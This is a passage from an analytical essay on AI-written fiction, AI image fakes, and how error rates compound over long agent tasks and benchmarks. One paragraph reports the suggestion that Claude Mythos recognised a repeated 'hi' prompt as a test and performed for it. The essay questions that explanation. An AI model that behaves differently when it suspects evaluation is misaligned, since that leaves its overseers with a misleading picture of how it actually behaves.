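In a similar case that autumn, the Caine Prize for African Writing reviewed its 2026 winner, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, after an article in *The Atlantic*. On 11 November the trustees announced on the prize's *Press* page that the award stood. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite. This may partly reflect which prizes people chose to check, but Coagulopath touched on another problem in 2024, when they conceded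 that ChatGPT "had to learn its writing style from somewhere". A 2025 essay in Gwern's directory, by a writer named Olang, is titled "I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me."

### Whether the writing is bad

Coagulopath tends to treat recognisable AI prose and bad prose as the same thing, as does the headline of 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. But readers can judge whether prose is good separately from whether AI wrote it. The Commonwealth judges praised Nazir's story for "a voice of restraint and quiet authority", and that opinion doesn't depend on who wrote it, though by Coagulopath's standards the praise is about as specific as "captivating". In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story about AI and grief and said openly that a new model had written it. Opinions of its quality still differed. TechRadar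 ran the headline *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*, while Mills, who used to run a flash fiction review, wrote in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* that it wasn't very good.

Coagulopath separates the two questions better in a 2026 essay on "The Sign Painter", a story by Claude Mythos that Anthropic printed in its report on the model. The painter, Teodor, has spent thirty-nine years resenting customers who want plain signs. He takes on an apprentice, watches her suffer the same disappointment, and makes peace with his trade. Coagulopath says the prose "doesn't sound ridiculously AI-written". Little of it matches the 2024 list, since the details are specific, such as a blue that took a week to mix and a tiny serpent in the K of a chemist's sign.

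Coagulopath now complains about plot and character. They say chatbots often write stories about eccentric old men in odd little shops. At the end of the story, Teodor no longer minds when the girl paints a cleaner line than he does, but nothing earlier suggested that he would mind. Coagulopath also finds the moral sinister, because the customers are right to want signs without decoration. Teodor argues that a man a hundred yards away must be able to tell coffee from a cobbler, and Coagulopath asks how a small flourish on a C could confuse anybody.

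That last objection is good. The claim that the apprentice does nothing is less fair, because Teodor says seeing her put the serpent in the K let him see his own habit from outside. Coagulopath also grants that the story is probably close to the lower bound of what the model can do. They don't know the prompt, and they suggest giving the model examples, having it revise, getting criticism from other models, and choosing the best of many attempts.

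Anthropic also reported that when a user typed only "hi" again and again, Claude Mythos wrote long serial stories, including one with two ducks and a shelf of prime numbers with names like Gerald and Maureen. Coagulopath objects that no ordinary user types "hi" hundreds of times, so the model could work out that this was a test, probably of creativity, and perform accordingly. "You told it to do that," they write. This may be why the model did something playful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because older Claude models received much the same prompt and behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, warned the user that it would stop replying and then did so.

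## What do failed prompts and high test scores show about AI progress?

Coagulopath argues that someone who fakes a photograph of a brick wall has to get every brick right, while a suspicious viewer only has to find one bad brick, such as one that is four feet long and bends in the middle. A generator that draws 95% of its bricks correctly is therefore not good enough, and the same reasoning applies to much more than pictures.

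If each brick is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ bricks are right with probability $p^n$. A wall of 100 bricks is perfect about 0.6% of the time when $p$ is 95%, and about 90% of the time when $p$ is 99.9%.

| Chance of getting each part right | All of 20 parts | All of 100 parts | All of 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
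| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who judges progress by looking for mistakes would therefore see no change for a long time, and then see the problem nearly vanish. A generator could go from 80% to 95% accuracy per brick, which removes three-quarters of its errors, and almost every large wall would still contain a mistake. A later improvement from 99% to 99.9% would make most walls perfect.

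### Where the sum goes wrong

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in pictures they often aren't. Suppose a generator draws half of its walls perfectly and gets 90% of the bricks right in the rest. It still averages 95% per brick, but half of its walls are perfect, compared with 0.6% if mistakes were independent.

Coagulopath also says that no model can draw a chessboard. A diffusion model has to get all 64 squares right, but a chatbot can write a short program that colours them in a loop, and every square will be right if the loop's rule is correct.

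The faker can also throw away the AI's failed attempts, which Coagulopath overlooks when they write that the AI has many chances to fail and only one to succeed. At 95% accuracy per brick, the faker would need about 170 attempts, on average, to get one perfect wall of 100 bricks, but at 99% they would need about three. The viewer can also be wrong. Builders cut bricks to fit corners and patch old walls with new ones, so one odd brick is weaker evidence of a fake than the calculation suggests.

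### Long tasks

The same arithmetic matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long, though a user watching any single step would hardly notice the difference.

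Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the generators of early 2024 mostly could not do. If an agent makes an error in 5% of its steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong. It would then complete 100 steps correctly 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% if it never checked. This works best where errors are easy to detect, since a program crash is easier to notice than a wrong assumption in a report.

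The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole, real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

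Suppose every project consisted of 100 independent details. Then a 2.5% success rate would correspond to getting 96.4% of details right, and 41.3% to getting 99.1% right. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, but in this model the error rate per detail only fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Real projects vary in length and some mistakes matter more than others, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, they show why a sudden jump on a test of finished work doesn't have to mean that the models acquired a new kind of ability, and why the 2.5% was a poor basis for predicting that agents would stay useless.

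### A lasting limit or a passing fault

Coagulopath expects developers to fix the brick problem "some day", but doesn't explain why they will succeed. Without a date, it is hard to say what would count against the prediction. The essay's forecasts are about pictures and the people who misuse them, not about when AI will match people in general. But Coagulopath treats the broken bricks as a temporary fault, which differs from how many critics interpreted later failures.

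In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer). The researchers tested the models on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed above a certain number of discs. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at roughly the same point even when the researchers gave them the correct algorithm. Near that point the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

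In his Communications of the ACM article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Gary Marcus took this as confirmation of a lasting limit. Marcus, whom Coagulopath had teased about AI hitting a wall, argued that the newest reasoning models still could not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data. He connected this to work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who had found that a model's reasoning steps can look correct even when its final answer is wrong.

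One Twitter post, with 12 million views, announced that Apple had proved the models don't really reason. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* accepts the experiments but rejects this interpretation. It says the researchers asked for every move, and people then described a failure to write them all out as an inability to reason. It also questions whether the models always had enough tokens to finish.

Arithmetic supports part of this objection. A tower of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would solve seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time, and twelve discs less than 2% of the time. So a small, constant error rate is enough to make accuracy collapse, and it would also explain why having the algorithm didn't help. It doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles got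 harder.

Marcus's conclusion was therefore too strong, but the failure did matter in practice. A model that can explain the method but loses its place at step 600 is of little use to someone who needs a thousand steps carried out. The obvious remedy, which also works for the chessboard, is for the model to write a program that makes the moves.

Some failures involve no long calculation. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) counts among its failures an attempt to use Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 as a coach, told to ask exactly one question at a time and keep each reply to a paragraph. The essay describes a wider pattern in which a model can describe the best way to solve a problem when asked directly, but doesn't apply it without a hint.

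It is hard to say whether this requires a breakthrough. If a small hint is enough, the model already has the knowledge, and developers can probably train it to use that knowledge more often. But the essay lists the same coaching failure for every non-reasoning GPT model before GPT-4.5, so several rounds of ordinary improvement had not removed it.

A failure may also be deliberate. In a footnote, Coagulopath suspects that OpenAI made DALL-E 3's pictures look shiny and fake on purpose, so that nobody could blame the company for a convincing deepfake. They have no direct evidence, but if they are right, neither the shine nor DALL-E 3's refusal to draw an ugly person shows what the technology could do.

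### Rerunning the prompt

One failed prompt can't show whether a model always makes a mistake or only sometimes does. Coagulopath's "Where's Waldo" request, the closest thing to a reasoning test in the essay, was a single attempt with ChatGPT in early 2024. A system that failed one time in twenty could have produced the same picture, though it would have been unlikely to fail on a single attempt.

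Researchers at Anthropic have a measure for this difference, which they call error incoherence. They divide a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time. A value of 1 means that its mistakes are random.

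Two models can both score 80% on an ordinary benchmark but fail in different ways. One always fails the same fifth of the questions, and the other has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong. If you ask every question five times and take the majority answer, the first model still scores 80% and the second rises to 94%. If you instead require all five answers to be correct, the first still scores 80% and the second falls to 33%.

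In the summer of 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 and found that their errors were more random on questions where they had reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain some of this, and the researchers' attempt to separate difficulty from reasoning length doesn't fully settle the question. If the pattern is real, screenshots of failures are less informative for reasoning models, because the same prompt may well succeed on the next attempt. Long tasks are also riskier, because an agent seldom gets several attempts at each step.

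### What the scores add

Coagulopath cites no test scores in the essay, but people usually cite them in response to a collection of failures like theirs. In ARC-AGI-3, a recent reasoning test from François Chollet, the player has to discover the rules of small game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%.

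Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). So about 30 points depended on the software around the model, and which of the two companies seems to be ahead depends on the setup. On either setup, the November results showed that the March scores were not a lasting limit.

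Other scores have stopped being useful. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in software projects, used to be a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

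Contamination raises the score and bad tests lower it, but a model that remembers the original fix can also pass a test that wrongly rejects every other solution. So near the top of the scale, a better score might come from better memory, and a programmer who solved every problem without seeing the original fixes could still lose points.

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, the evidence closest to Coagulopath's way of working. They built a set of 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. Essayists also look for embarrassing mistakes, but Kelly and colleagues did so systematically and then measured how often 18 models failed.

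The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The average would have stayed at about 97% if the models had missed the same few questions every time. If the mistakes were independent, about five attempts would bring it down to 86%. The remaining mistakes are evidently at least partly unpredictable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the models.

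Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Coagulopath's method finds the worst performance, or at least some tasks that models did badly in 2024. However, a model that is right 97% of the time on questions chosen to be hard for machines is much better than a collection of its failures would suggest.

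### The lazy fraudster

Coagulopath's hope that fraudsters are too lazy to hide the signs rests mostly on how crude the known fakes are. The organiser of the Willy Wonka event could have corrected the gibberish on the flyers with free design software, or paid a freelancer almost nothing to fix it. Coagulopath imagines the person behind the Facebook pictures as an exhausted contract worker who has to produce 600 items a day for a boss who doesn't care about quality either. That would be one a minute over a ten-hour shift. The worker is a caricature, but people in that position would have little reason to check the bricks in the pictures.

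The evidence for the general claim is thin. Coagulopath estimates that over 90% of these fakers are careless, but they base this on a glance at their own Facebook feed, where a careful fake would not have stood out. They acknowledge that they don't know whether cleverer con artists are escaping notice.

A careless fraud can also succeed. Families bought tickets to the Willy Wonka event despite the flyers, and the outcry came when they saw the venue. Given the improvement in lettering that GIJN described, a lazy organiser would now probably get a cleaner flyer without extra effort. Coagulopath writes that "Capabilities advance, but human ineptitude is forever", but ineptitude only gives a fraudster away as long as using the tool well takes skill.

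Coagulopath's second reason to expect crude fakes is what they call the Nigerian Prince effect. Scammers don't benefit from writing clever emails, because anyone who asks critical questions would never have paid anyway. An obvious scam saves them from long conversations with people who will eventually see through it.

This reasoning depends on what those conversations cost. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000 and each conversation takes $20 worth of the scammer's time. Replying is then worthwhile only if the person has more than a 2% chance of paying. If an AI agent can hold the conversation for 20 cents, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so sceptical people become worth pursuing and a more convincing message becomes profitable.

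Agents could supply the missing effort in other ways. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison (2026), complains that "Work costs nothing to an LLM". Unlike a person, an agent would not get bored long before generating 170 brick walls. Cantrill's complaint, though, was that models without any laziness pile up garbage and make software systems larger instead of better. A faker's agent also needs the judgment to recognise which of the 170 walls is the good one. This is probably no longer much of an obstacle for portraits, as the best AI models are now better than people at telling fakes from photographs. It may still be one for bricks and chain links, if visual perception is where models most often fail.

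The brick argument is less reassuring when applied to fraud. A faker has to get everything right to fool one determined investigator, but a fraudster who sends a message to 10,000 people will have ten victims if only one in a thousand believes it.

In the footnote about DALL-E 3, Coagulopath predicts that deepfakes will trigger "a major tragedy or crisis" at some point. This is compatible with their view that most fakers are lazy, because one diligent faker is enough to cause a crisis. But they think people can easily learn to distrust pictures as they already distrust words, a comparison they take from the cartoonist Randall Munroe.

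People relied on photographs when they would not have relied on a stranger's word, partly because a convincing fake took skill and time. It may be easy for them to stop trusting photographs, and fakes would then fool fewer of them, but someone with a real photograph of a crime would also find it harder to convince anybody.
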